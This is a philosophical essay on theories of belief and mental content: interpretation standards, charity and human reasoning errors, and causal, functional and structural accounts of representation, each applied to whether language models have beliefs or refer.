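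Suppose there are twenty of these judgments, and that Emanuel also judges "She is standing in front of me". If "she" refers to Elsie, twenty of his judgments are true and one is false; if it refers to Celia, the numbers are reversed. An interpreter who counts truths would therefore choose Elsie, which Williamson calls "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad". But Emanuel would be right about Elsie only by accident, so he would not *know* any of those twenty things about her, whereas he knows that Celia is in front of him because he can see her. Williamson therefore proposes that interpreters maximise knowledge. He thinks this also explains why causal links, such as Emanuel's view of Celia, matter to reference, since we gain knowledge through them.

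The example is less damaging to the weighted version of the truth standard. Jackman holds that we are all implicitly and very firmly committed to perception and memory having a causal structure. Emanuel would presumably give up all twenty judgments before he gave up the idea that he was thinking about the woman he was looking at. According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*, Lewis similarly allowed the descriptions that fix a name's reference to include the name's causal relations to things in the world.

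McGlynn argues that these cases don't depend on knowledge. Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia's reflection, so his judgment that she is standing in front of him is false, and he makes no other judgment of that sort. He knows nothing about her under the heading "she", yet he still seems to be thinking about Celia. The example is a little artificial, because he would normally also notice, and know, the colour of her hair, but it is hard to believe that he would stop thinking about Celia if he failed to notice it. The principle of humanity counts him as thinking about her because we would think about the woman we could see if we were in his position. The reasons standard does too, because his experience gives him reason to believe she is there.

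A committed holist might object to relying on such examples at all. On this view, the interpreter's job is to find the general rule for the word "she" across many uses, and one odd use may not show which standard finds the right rule. McGlynn accepts that this is a serious objection but notes that it counts equally against Williamson's example and his own.

### What coherence leaves open

J. R. G. Williams defends the reasons standard in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), largely because he thinks coherence allows too many interpretations. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, gives the example of Sally, a prehistoric human who steps out of the path of a rock. The obvious interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and wants to avoid it. On a perverse interpretation, she believes it is moving away, wants it to hit her, and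 thinks that stepping aside will make it turn round and hit her. Given those attitudes, she should step aside. She would need strange starting assumptions about how a thing's appearance relates to its movement, but coherence puts no limit on starting assumptions.

The bubble puzzle is an argument that further observation might never expose such assumptions, because some bizarre interpretations would fit the evidence however much we gathered. Lewis sketched the argument in 1984, and Williams worked out the details in *Representational Scepticism* (2016).

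Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. On the ordinary interpretation, he believes that he lives in a world like ours and wants to be rich in it. On the bubble interpretation, he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like *that*. Suppose the two interpretations assign these probabilities and values:

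| Possible world | Probability (ordinary) | Value (ordinary) | Probability (bubble) | Value (bubble) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl hits the seesaw, normal world | 0.49 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Karl hits the seesaw, bubble world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 100 |
| Karl does nothing, normal world | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Karl does nothing, bubble world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

On the ordinary interpretation, the expected value of hitting the seesaw is (0.49 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.5 = 98. It is also 98 on the bubble interpretation. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both, so the two interpretations explain equally well why he hits it.

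To generalise the trick, group together all the possible worlds that agree on everything Karl could ever perceive or directly do, and call each group a cell. The value of an act A is then

V(A) = Σ P(c | A) V(c),

where the sum runs over the cells c in which he does A, and V(c) is the average value of the worlds in c, weighted by their probability. Only the totals for whole cells affect his choice. An interpreter can therefore move probability and value around inside a cell as she likes, as long as its total probability and average value stay the same. New evidence won't expose the change, because anything Karl could learn either rules out a whole cell or leaves it intact, and the proportions inside a surviving cell never alter.

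The formula comes from evidential decision theory, which measures an act's value by how good things are likely to be given that one does it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which holds fixed the probabilities of whatever the act can't influence, such as the state of the world outside the bubble. Williams found that Lewis's sketch, which swapped only one pair of worlds, can fail on causal decision theory. If we swap only the top two rows of the table, the bubble background gets a probability of 0.5, and the causal value of hitting the seesaw falls from 98 to 50. That would change Karl's choice if he had an alternative worth 60. But swapping the normal and bubble worlds throughout, as the table does, keeps the value at 98, so a version of the puzzle arises on both theories.

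If coherence were the only standard, there would be no fact about whether Karl believes in distant stars or in a void that begins just past the horizon. Hardly anyone would accept this about people.

### Reasons or natural properties

An interpreter using any of the other four standards can reject the bubble interpretation. It gives Karl false beliefs about the stars that nobody in his place would have. Williams himself rejects it because Karl has no *reason* to believe in the void. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams distinguishes structural rationality, which concerns only the pattern of someone's attitudes, from substantive rationality, which also depends on what the attitudes are about. A person whose deepest desire is for a saucer of mud may pursue it with perfect consistency, but she has no good reason to want it.

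Williams gives a similar example about belief. Someone has examined five hundred emeralds and found them all green. These emeralds are also all "grue", a made-up term for things that are green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and first observed after it. Depending on her prior beliefs, she can coherently conclude either that all emeralds are green or that all are grue. But on a plausible view of evidence, her observations give her reason to believe only the first conclusion. Other things being equal, this counts in favour of interpreting her as believing that all emeralds are green.

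This gives the reasons standard an advantage over truth and knowledge, which can't be used directly to decide whether anyone wants mud. But Siantonas (2023), whose thesis combines Williamson's approach with Williams's, argues that a theory is no worse for focusing on belief alone. The reasons standard also has a drawback, because it requires facts about what people have reason to believe and want. Pautz observes that Williams doesn't explain those facts in naturalistic terms, and adds that Williams gives no master argument for making rationality part of what belief is.

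Lewis's remedy was to add a constraint about the world, which favors interpretations that use more natural properties. Roughly, a property is more natural if it has a shorter definition in the terms of fundamental physics. Green is more natural than grue, so if an interpretation that uses green and one that uses grue otherwise fit equally well, the one that uses green is correct. This constraint doesn't seem to require facts about reasons. But it works best for language, where an interpreter assigns a property to each predicate and can compare how natural the properties are. Karl's degrees of belief in whole possible worlds aren't divided into words, and Williams finds it much harder to see how to extend the idea to them unless thought is like a language.

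Williams also thinks he can explain why natural properties matter. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), he argues that good explanations use natural properties, such as redness, rather than contrived ones, and that we have reason to believe good explanations. An interpreter who interprets a subject as responsive to reasons will therefore tend to attribute concepts of natural properties to her. The same reasoning rules out interpreting "Rome" as referring to an area 100 miles south of Rome.

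The two remedies differ in how well they explain thought about moral wrongness. Two communities may blame people for quite different acts and still seem to share a concept of wrongness, disagreeing only about which acts are wrong. Wrongness isn't obviously close to anything in physics, so its naturalness doesn't explain well how both communities can think about it. Williams argues that people have reason to blame others only for acting wrongly, so a concept that regularly leads to blame is best interpreted as the concept of wrongness. This favours the reasons standard, but only for those who agree that the communities share a concept.

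Chalmers suggested a less demanding solution to the bubble puzzle. If perception already represents ordinary spatial relations, thought could inherit this content through inference, and coherence might then be enough. Williams doubts this, because a deviant relation could match ordinary distance everywhere within the bubble and differ only outside it. The bubble can be large enough to contain everything the subject's ancestors ever met, so a perceptual state whose function is to detect ordinary distance may equally have the function of detecting the deviant relation. Williams concedes that a more detailed theory of perception might avoid this problem.

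### A place the interpreter cannot imagine

An interpreter can easily imagine standing in Tomas's kitchen, but it is much harder to know what to imagine when the subject is a system trained only on text. She could picture a person who had read all of that text and done nothing else, but she would understand the text with concepts she acquired by tasting sugar and being rained on. She could instead put herself in the place of the people who wrote it. This might help her predict many of the system's answers, since the system learned to continue their writing. But some of those people believed that sugar is sweet because they had tasted it, and the system can't have that reason.

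An interpreter might keep only the more abstract part of Grandy's principle, that a subject's attitudes should hang together in a pattern like ours. That is close to the coherence standard, and it raises the bubble puzzle again, this time with a very small bubble. If the system only receives and produces text, all the worlds that contain the same text for it are in the same cell. An interpreter relying on coherence alone could not then distinguish a belief that sugar is sweet from a belief that people write that sugar is sweet.

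Unlike the principle of humanity, the reasons standard doesn't require the interpreter to imagine being the subject. Suppose a system bets on black after six reds. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would suspect that the system thinks black is due, since many of us would think so. An interpreter following the reasons standard should first look for an explanation that makes sense of the bet, for instance that the system thinks both colours are equally likely and doesn't care which it picks.

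Williams wants his theory to cover octopuses, aliens and future general AI. He first required each belief to correspond to a separate inner state, partly to exclude a machine that looks up every response in a giant table. Pautz objected that this would also exclude a possible person whose brain was a neural network without such states. Williams then dropped the requirement and let the form of an interpretation depend on how the subject works inside.

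But Pautz still needs to explain why such a subject has reasons. He is attracted to the view that only a system with parts whose function is to produce true beliefs has reasons for belief, and it isn't obvious that training to predict text creates that function. He also mentions philosophers who hold that only conscious subjects have any reasons for belief. If they are right, we can't use the reasons standard to determine what an unconscious system believes.

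The difference in circumstances matters more for some topics than for others. Charles knows about Caesar only from books and teachers, so a text-only system's position is fairly similar to his. Arithmetic also depends much less on the senses than tastes or colours do. But a person sees 9.11 as one numeral, while a language model may receive it in several pieces. Nobody knows what it would be like to learn decimals that way, although researchers can study which mistakes it would make more likely.

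## Human reasoning errors and the least a believer must manage

Psychologists have found that people repeatedly make certain reasoning mistakes, even on short problems that give them all the information they need. No one concludes that these people have no beliefs. This seems to count against the rationality constraint, because it suggests that a subject can have beliefs without reasoning well. Whether it refutes the constraint depends on how bad the mistakes are and how much good reasoning the constraint requires.

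### Four cards and a bank teller

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. In the version that Ludwig describes, four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subject must say which cards she needs to turn over to find out whether this rule is true of them:

If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other.

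Only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule, so the subject should turn over the E and the 4. Most people choose the E and the 5, or the E alone. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports that only five of 128 university students solved a problem of this form. Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird showed some subjects the hidden sides after they had chosen. Many agreed that a card they had ignored broke the rule, but still insisted they hadn't needed to look at it.

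People do much better when the rule is realistic. When the cards were envelopes and the rule was "If it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 of 24 subjects answered correctly. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* that it is especially easy to reason with rules about what someone must or may do, such as the rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled.

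Adding the word "not" also changes the results. Suppose the rule says that a card with a vowel does *not* have an odd number on the other side. The right cards are now the E and the 5, and people still tend to choose them. They seem to get this version right only because they pick whichever cards the rule mentions, a habit psychologists call matching bias.

The other famous example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published it in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? About 85 percent of 142 students chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

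P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller).

Stich describes a similar experiment in which people thought a man was more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how closely the man resembles the typical Republican and the typical lawyer, and then average the two. If he seems 80 percent likely to be a Republican and 20 percent likely to be a lawyer, the average is 50 percent, but the probability that he is both can't be above 20 percent.

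The wording matters here too. In a problem about a health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent of subjects gave a higher figure for the second group. When asked instead how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only about 25 percent did.

Some subjects may have understood the questions differently. Ludwig points out that when a card sharp says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace", we also take him to mean that every ace has the mark. A subject who understands the vowel rule in this two-way sense has a good reason to turn over the 5, which might have a consonant on the other side. But she would then need to turn over all four cards, since the C might have an odd number on the back and the 4 might have a vowel. The two-way reading therefore doesn't make her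 answer right, whereas version order did for the decimals. It explains why she chose the 5 but not why she left out the others, which Ludwig suggests was due to inattention.

### Replies to the experiments

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), Cohen argued that no experiment could show that normal people are irrational. As Stich explains the argument, we can build a theory of good reasoning only from people's intuitions about which particular inferences are good. A psychologist describing people's underlying competence must use the same intuitions, so she will arrive at the same theory. People's competence must therefore be rational, and their mistakes come from things like inattention and poor memory. Similarly, a slip of the tongue doesn't show that a speaker has the wrong grammar.

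Cohen's argument keeps the rationality constraint and makes the experiments irrelevant to it. But Stich objects that people may differ in their competence at reasoning, just as they differ in the languages they speak. There would then be several theories of good reasoning, and Cohen gives no way to choose between them. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, add that standards of reasoning, unlike English grammar, have improved. Modern ideas of probability are only about three hundred years old, and students who learn some statistics reason better about everyday problems. Both objections are convincing, since untrained intuition goes wrong in Linda's case.

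Dennett held the strictest form of the constraint. When someone sincerely contradicts herself, he wrote, there is "no coherent intentional description of such an impasse" (quoted by Stich). Stich replies that we have no trouble describing Wason's subjects. They understood the instructions, believed they needed certain cards, and defended this belief with some vigour. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks belief requires perfect rationality.

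Dennett also suggested that natural selection would make any evolved creature rational. Stich objects with the example of rats that ate food with an unusual taste and then became ill from radiation. They avoided that taste afterwards, even when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. Most illnesses in wild rats may have nothing to do with unusual food, and if so, this habit usually leads them to the wrong conclusion. Selection could still favour it, because avoiding harmless food does a rat less harm than eating poison. Training could likewise give a language model habits that earn rewards without leading to true beliefs.

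Davidson allowed for irrationality as long as it was local, and Ludwig quotes him calling it a "perturbation of reason". To say that a subject has chosen the wrong card, an experimenter must already assume that she can tell vowels from consonants, wants to follow the instructions, and chose the card because she thought it would help. Without these assumptions, the experimenter can say only that she touched a piece of cardboard. Ludwig also reports Ernest Sosa's comparison with eyesight, which is that people can see even if their vision falls short of some superhuman standard.

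The experiments therefore don't refute Davidson. But they don't support him much either, because he never said how irrational someone can be and still have beliefs. He ruled out "great or obvious deviations from rationality", and Labinaz objects that this doesn't let us tell a great deviation from a minor one. A defender of Davidson could dismiss any error psychologists discover as local, so no experiment would count against the constraint.

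Stich replaces the constraint with similarity. He suggests that when we say someone has a belief, we assume that she is like us in the relevant ways. We can easily imagine choosing the wrong card, so we can easily describe someone who does. But we can't imagine believing that a rabbit is both on the grass and not on the grass, so if someone seems to say this, we suspect the translation. This account fits our everyday practice well and is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, but it makes belief depend on who is interpreting. Two interpreters with different weaknesses in reasoning could disagree about whether the same system had beliefs without either being wrong.

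Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five principles of charity, ranging in strength from the rule that we shouldn't assume in advance that people are irrational to the rule that we should never interpret them as irrational. They defend the middle one, which lets us call people irrational only when we have an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing instead of reasoning properly. Matching bias is such an account for the selection task, and averaging is one for the Republican lawyer.

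They also cite Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A charitable translator might remove the contradiction, but that would misrepresent Hegel, who meant to challenge the principle that contradictions are never true.

This is a sensible rule of method, and it means giving up the strong versions of charity. It doesn't define belief, so it is compatible with a weak version of the constraint. It also isn't always enough to identify which kind of error we have found. For example, treating the digits after the decimal point as a whole number would explain the wrong answers about decimals, but people also order software versions that way.

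### Some inferences, but not all

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, still requires a believer to be rational, but sets a lower standard. She must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would seem useful to her given what she believes and wants, and remove some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies among her beliefs.

The opposite extreme is deductive closure, which requires a subject to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. No finite system can do this. If a system believes it is raining, it must also believe that it is raining or there is one elephant in the room, that it is raining or there are two elephants, and so on for every number. A finite memory can't hold all of these. The weaker requirement that the system could work out each consequence if asked is also impossible to meet, because some of the numbers are so long that the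 system couldn't get to the end of the sentence in its lifetime.

Perfect consistency is also out of reach. One general way to check whether a set of beliefs could all be true is to try every combination of truth and falsehood for the simple sentences in them. There are 2ⁿ combinations for *n* simple sentences, so 3 sentences give 8 combinations and 150 give more than 10⁴⁵. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations a second would need about three billion times the age of the universe to check that many. Faster methods work for many sets of beliefs, but no known method is fast for all of them.

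Cherniak also considers a weaker ideal, on which a believer makes every inference that seems useful to her. This is still too much to require for belief. Many mathematicians have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the usual axioms. When Cherniak wrote, nobody had worked it out, but nobody denied that these mathematicians believed the axioms. It would even be irrational to try to make every useful inference, because it would leave no time for anything more urgent.

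But a believer must make some inferences. Cherniak imagines someone who supposedly believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that she is standing below the dam. She also wants to live. If she never infers that the dam will break, or anything else useful, we can't use these beliefs to predict anything she will do. Cherniak concludes that the right standard must require some inferences but not perfect reasoning, because only such a standard lets us predict what real people do from their beliefs.

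This is a strong argument about what a useful theory of belief needs, though it doesn't settle what makes a state a belief.

### What "some" rules out

The word "some" does exclude the person below the dam and someone who only ever infers "it is raining and it is raining" from "it is raining". A creature that behaves at random is harder to exclude, because it will eventually do something appropriate to any beliefs we attribute to it. Cherniak therefore adds that a believer must also avoid enough *inappropriate* actions.

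Dennett asked what could guide our choice of a standard between these hopeless cases and perfection. Cherniak answers that psychology can, because it shows which inferences people find easy and which beliefs they are likely to have in mind together. Suppose a man is thinking both that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet and that he is playing it. If he can't conclude that his landlord will be angry, something is badly wrong. The failure is much less serious if he has both beliefs but hasn't thought of them together, since people often keep their beliefs in separate compartments.

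This makes the standard reasonably clear for people, though some borderline cases remain unclear. It helps less with a language model, because we don't have a comparable theory of which inferences should be easy for a model. If we use the human order of difficulty, we are judging the model by its similarity to us, as Stich suggested. If we call an inference easy whenever the model gets it right, the model can never fail an easy one. To avoid both problems, we would need to use our knowledge of how the model works to predict which inferences will be easy for it, and then test the prediction.

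Cherniak and Stich later imagined people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. If such people are possible, there is no particular inference that every believer must make. Ludwig doubts that they are possible, because the hard inferences involve the same concepts as the easy ones, and he holds that no one can have those concepts without grasping the simplest inferences.

The dispute matters for a word like "plus" because a system might make enough useful inferences to count as having beliefs and still not mean addition by "plus". To settle what the system means by the word, we would need to know which inferences involving "plus" it has to make, and a requirement to make "some" useful inferences doesn't specify which.

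### The same mistakes in language models

Abe and colleagues gave nine language models 160 selection tasks. Half used arbitrary rules, like the one about vowels, and half used rules about duties and prohibitions. All nine models did better on the second kind, as people do. These are the percentages that four of them got right when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Model | Duties and prohibitions | Arbitrary rules |
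|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Some models also showed signs of matching bias. On rules about duties, Llama 3.3 70B always chose the card with the false second part when the rule mentioned what was on that card, but only 47.5 percent of the time when it didn't. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B chose the card every time in both cases. Abe and colleagues didn't test any people, but in the earlier experiments they cite, fewer than 10 percent of people solved the arbitrary version, so even Gemma 3 4B did slightly better than people usually do.

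Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave the same everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one problem, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the subject must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models nearly always got this right. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to answer "colder". This failure may not be bad reasoning, since a reader could reasonably assume that the story mentions the stove because it heats the soup.

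People got 71 percent of the answers right. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like theirs, got 61 percent. GPT-5.2 got 87 percent and DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent, but their answers were less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan also altered the activity of units inside language models and found that units sensitive to a story's particular content did more to produce human-like answers than units sensitive to its abstract structure. They conclude that both models and people rely heavily on matching patterns, though for people they infer this from behaviour alone.

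These similarities answer an objection to attributing beliefs to a language model. If choosing the wrong card doesn't show that a student has no beliefs, it doesn't show that a model has none. But the similarities give us no positive reason to attribute beliefs to the model, because a system with no beliefs might make the same mistakes if it had learned to continue text written by people who made them.

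New problems make simple copying less likely. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 383 generated logic problems, many about unfamiliar things such as an alchemist's substances. A theory of human reasoning predicted a particular fallacy for each problem. Models that ranked higher in general ability didn't get more answers right, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the predicted fallacies. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and the most advanced models tested were from early 2025.

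The problems were new, so the models can't have memorised the answers, but they could have learned the fallacies as general patterns. Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have trained on more examples of bad human reasoning. So we would expect human-like errors whether or not the models have beliefs, and finding such errors is little evidence either way.

An error can be a model's own even if the model learned it from people. A gambler whose father taught him that black is "due" after six reds still believes it. We attribute the belief to him because it affects how he bets, what he expects and what he tells his friends. To decide whether a model believes an error, we would similarly need to check whether the cause of the wrong answer also affects its other answers as a belief would.

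GPT-5.2 reasons more accurately than Gemma 4 12B but less like people do. If having beliefs depended on resembling people, Gemma 4 12B would have the better claim to them. Stich's account points toward that conclusion, at least if GPT-5.2's errors are ones we can't imagine making. On Cherniak's account, being less like us doesn't weaken GPT-5.2's claim, because the claim depends on how many of the useful inferences it makes.

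## Theories on which content does not come from good reasoning

On Stich's and Cherniak's accounts, whether GPT-5.2 has beliefs depends on how it reasons. Other philosophers start with something simpler, such as a fuel gauge. Its needle moves with the fuel, so it can show, rightly or wrongly, that a tank is half full without reasoning. If mental content comes from connections like this, a system could reason very badly and still have states with determinate content.

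A theory of this sort must give necessary and sufficient conditions for a state S to represent X. It must also allow for error, so those conditions must sometimes hold when S occurs without X.

### A cow on a dark night

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), compared mental states to signals. Roughly, a state S carries the information that there is a horse when

P(horse | S, k) = 1 and P(horse | k) < 1,

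where k is whatever the receiver already knows. Suppose that horses trigger a certain state in Nora, and that now and then a cow on a dark night triggers it too. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and that Nora mistakes the cow for one. But given the state, the probability of a horse is less than 1. What has a probability of 1 is that there is a horse or a cow on a dark night. If the state represents *that*, Nora is right about the cow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and the frog with its flies-or-bees has the same problem.

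Accepting less than certainty doesn't help. Suppose horses cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of the state, and cows on dark nights cause the other 5. Then P(horse | S) is 0.95, while P(horse or cow on a dark night | S) is still 1. An "or" statement is always at least as probable as either of its parts, so if we assign the state whatever content best correlates with it, we will tend to choose one on which Nora is never wrong.

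Dretske answered that the content is fixed while Nora is learning, when a teacher corrects her and only horses trigger the state. Jerry Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would also have triggered the state during the lessons if one had appeared. So even then, the state was reliable evidence only that something was either a horse or a cow on a dark night. We also can't simply say that the state represents what triggers it in good conditions, because if good conditions are just the ones in which Nora identifies horses correctly, we have already assumed that the state is about horses.

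Fodor's own proposal, asymmetric dependence, is based on which connection depends on the other. Cows on dark nights trigger Nora's state S only because they look like horses. If horses stopped triggering S, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, perhaps because Nora bought better glasses, horses would still trigger it. Fodor's proposal is that S means "horse" when horses reliably cause S and every other cause of S depends on that connection in this one-sided way. Nora makes an error when one of the dependent causes triggers S. S can therefore mean "horse" even if Nora reasons badly and is not right very often.

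But horses and dark cows both trigger the state by looking horsey. If horsey looks stopped triggering it, neither animal would trigger it, so Fodor's test may show that the state means "horsey-looking thing" and that Nora was right about the cow. Fodor could reply that Nora also recognises horses by their whinnying, by hoofprints and by what people tell her, so no single appearance is responsible for the whole connection. This reply may work for Nora, but not for a frog with only one way of detecting flies. It is also unclear why the cow connection depends on the horse connection. The obvious explanation is that Nora takes the cow for a horse, but this assumes the content that the theory was meant to explain.

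Text-only language models have a harder version of the problem, since horses have never directly triggered any of their internal states. Iwan Williams (not the Williams who defends the reasons standard) retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which messages usually follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it can't connect the word with coconuts.

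One could reply that the octopus's states correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with coconuts. Iwan Williams doubts that this is enough to make the states about coconuts, because people so often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. Fodor's test also seems to imply that a model's state is about the word "horse" rather than about horses. The model would respond to the word in the same way if every horse vanished tomorrow, but if it stopped responding to words, it could get no information about horses.

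### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan argues in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that a state represents whatever made it useful. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only pumping is their function. For Millikan, what a state represents depends on the mechanisms that use it. A state S represents X if those mechanisms survived because S corresponded to X on the occasions when they succeeded. Grindrod (2024) describes her example of the bee dance in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Bees that watch the dance fly where it directs them, which helps them only if there is nectar there. The dance therefore represents where the nectar is, and it is wrong if there is none there.

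This view avoids the problem of the cow. If Nora learned to recognise horses because a riding teacher praised her for spotting them, cows on dark nights did nothing to establish the habit. The view even allows a state to be wrong nearly every time it occurs. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually running from the wind, but rabbits bolt because the rustle is occasionally a fox, so the state that makes them bolt represents danger. An interpreter who followed Wilson's rule and maximised true beliefs would instead say that the state represents rustling.

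A state's function doesn't always settle its content, however. Most things that frogs have snapped at were flies, and were also small, dark and moving. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander looks at the mechanism that produces a state rather than the mechanisms that use it. On her theory, the frog's visual system has the function of responding to small dark moving things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has perceived it correctly. On Millikan's theory, the frog has made a mistake. Iwan Williams follows Nicholas Shea, who asks which property explains why the habit lasted. It lasted because the things frogs ate were nutritious, not because they were dark. This favours Millikan's verdict, but leaves open whether the frog's state is about flies or food.

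Training selects some habits over others, so a language model can have functions too. As Grindrod reports, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting the next word is a task purely about words, which left him sceptical that a model's output could mean anything. He has since modified his view. The argument is weaker for a chatbot built for a practical task. If a clinic builds one to sort patients by urgency, it succeeds only if it is right about their rashes and fevers, so its states could have the function of tracking them.

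Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that later training can give a model functions of this kind, because people then reward it for true answers. They add that it might acquire a standard of correctness from examples in a prompt, or learn the rules of noughts and crosses from records of play. Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal stage of training made the difference, since GPT-3 was already impressive without it. This objection isn't very persuasive, because what makes a system impressive need not be what gives its states content. His argument about the first stage of training is better. Suppose engineers trained a model on texts in an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing. The model could learn to continue those texts very well, so learning to continue texts doesn't by itself give a model a function that concerns the world.

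### Maps inside the model

A railway map represents a network by sharing its structure. Similarly, a set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things if we can assign a thing f(a) to each state a so that

a R b if and only if f(a) R* f(b).

In Iwan Williams's example, the states are cells in a rat's brain, each most active in a particular place. R is a strong connection between two cells, and R* is the relation between two places that are next to each other.

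Such correspondences are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Theorists therefore also require the system to exploit the correspondence. Iwan Williams takes this to mean that the relations between the internal states must affect what the system does, and that the system must succeed at its tasks *because* those relations match the ones in the world. The match with the asteroids doesn't count, because it doesn't help the frog catch prey. Error is a mismatch between the internal relations and the ones in the world, as when a rat takes a wrong turn because its internal map puts two distant rooms side by side.

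Some evidence suggests that language models have useful structure. Iwan Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues on models that could name the capital of Poland. At certain layers the model added a particular vector to its activations, and without that step it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the prompt was about China pushed the model towards "Beijing", and for Somalia, towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but the results still suggest that relations between activations affect the answers.

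It is harder to say what these relations match. Texts about France often mention Paris, so a structure that matches countries with their capitals will also match words that tend to occur together. Iwan Williams suggests testing cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to better fit either geography or word statistics, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues ran part of this test. They shifted activations away from a city's true latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at naming its country. But they didn't test the correspondence with word statistics, and they scored answers by whether they were true, which Williams thinks is the wrong measure for models that had only learned to predict text.

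He explains why with an invented case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has made a mistake if its task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict what people write. He argues that pretraining gives a model only the prediction task, while later training on human ratings can give it the task of answering truthfully. A model with only the prediction task might still represent geography because doing so helps it predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the right answer and then change it.

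The ratings raise the disjunction problem again. If hardly anyone has heard about Kraków, the raters will keep rewarding "Warsaw". They reward answers that they believe, and most of these are also true, so training may have selected for either property. The structural theory can't settle which by itself, because it relies on the training history to determine what the task is.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

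Saul Kripke's theory of names avoids the disjunction problem, because what a name refers to doesn't depend on what triggers its use. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* illustrates the theory with Martha, who lives on a remote island and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. When she repeats this, she is talking about Obama, even though her only belief about him is false. By Wilson's rule, she would be talking about someone born outside the United States.

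According to Kripke, someone first gives a person a name, and other speakers then pick it up from one another. A speaker's use of the name refers to X if it belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to the naming of X. Speakers can therefore refer to X even if they are wrong about almost everything about X. Hilary Putnam held a similar view of words for kinds of thing. In his 1975 thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam argued that even before anyone knew any chemistry, our word "water" referred only to the liquid on Earth, because that was what people had around them when they used the word. He also thought that speakers can leave it to experts to say what a word applies to.

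Kripke added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the earlier speaker did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you start a new chain. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but he argues that they don't need this one. The intention serves to keep later uses consistent with earlier ones, and he thinks engineers achieve this by building models to use words as the training texts do. On his account, "Obama" in a model's output therefore refers to Obama.

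Mitchell Green objected that models don't use words the way people do, because models process vectors and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that to refer with a name, a model only has to continue people's practice of using it, by whatever mechanism. This seems right, since on Kripke's theory a speaker can refer to Obama without being able to recognise him.

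Green's alternative starts from what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which Green understands as producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who says "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb, has still used a word for dogs. Green thinks language models know enough grammar to do the same. Koch answers that a phatic act also requires an intention to speak the language, since someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go". He adds that grammar can't connect a name with any particular person. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", he hasn't referred to a stranger who happens to have it.

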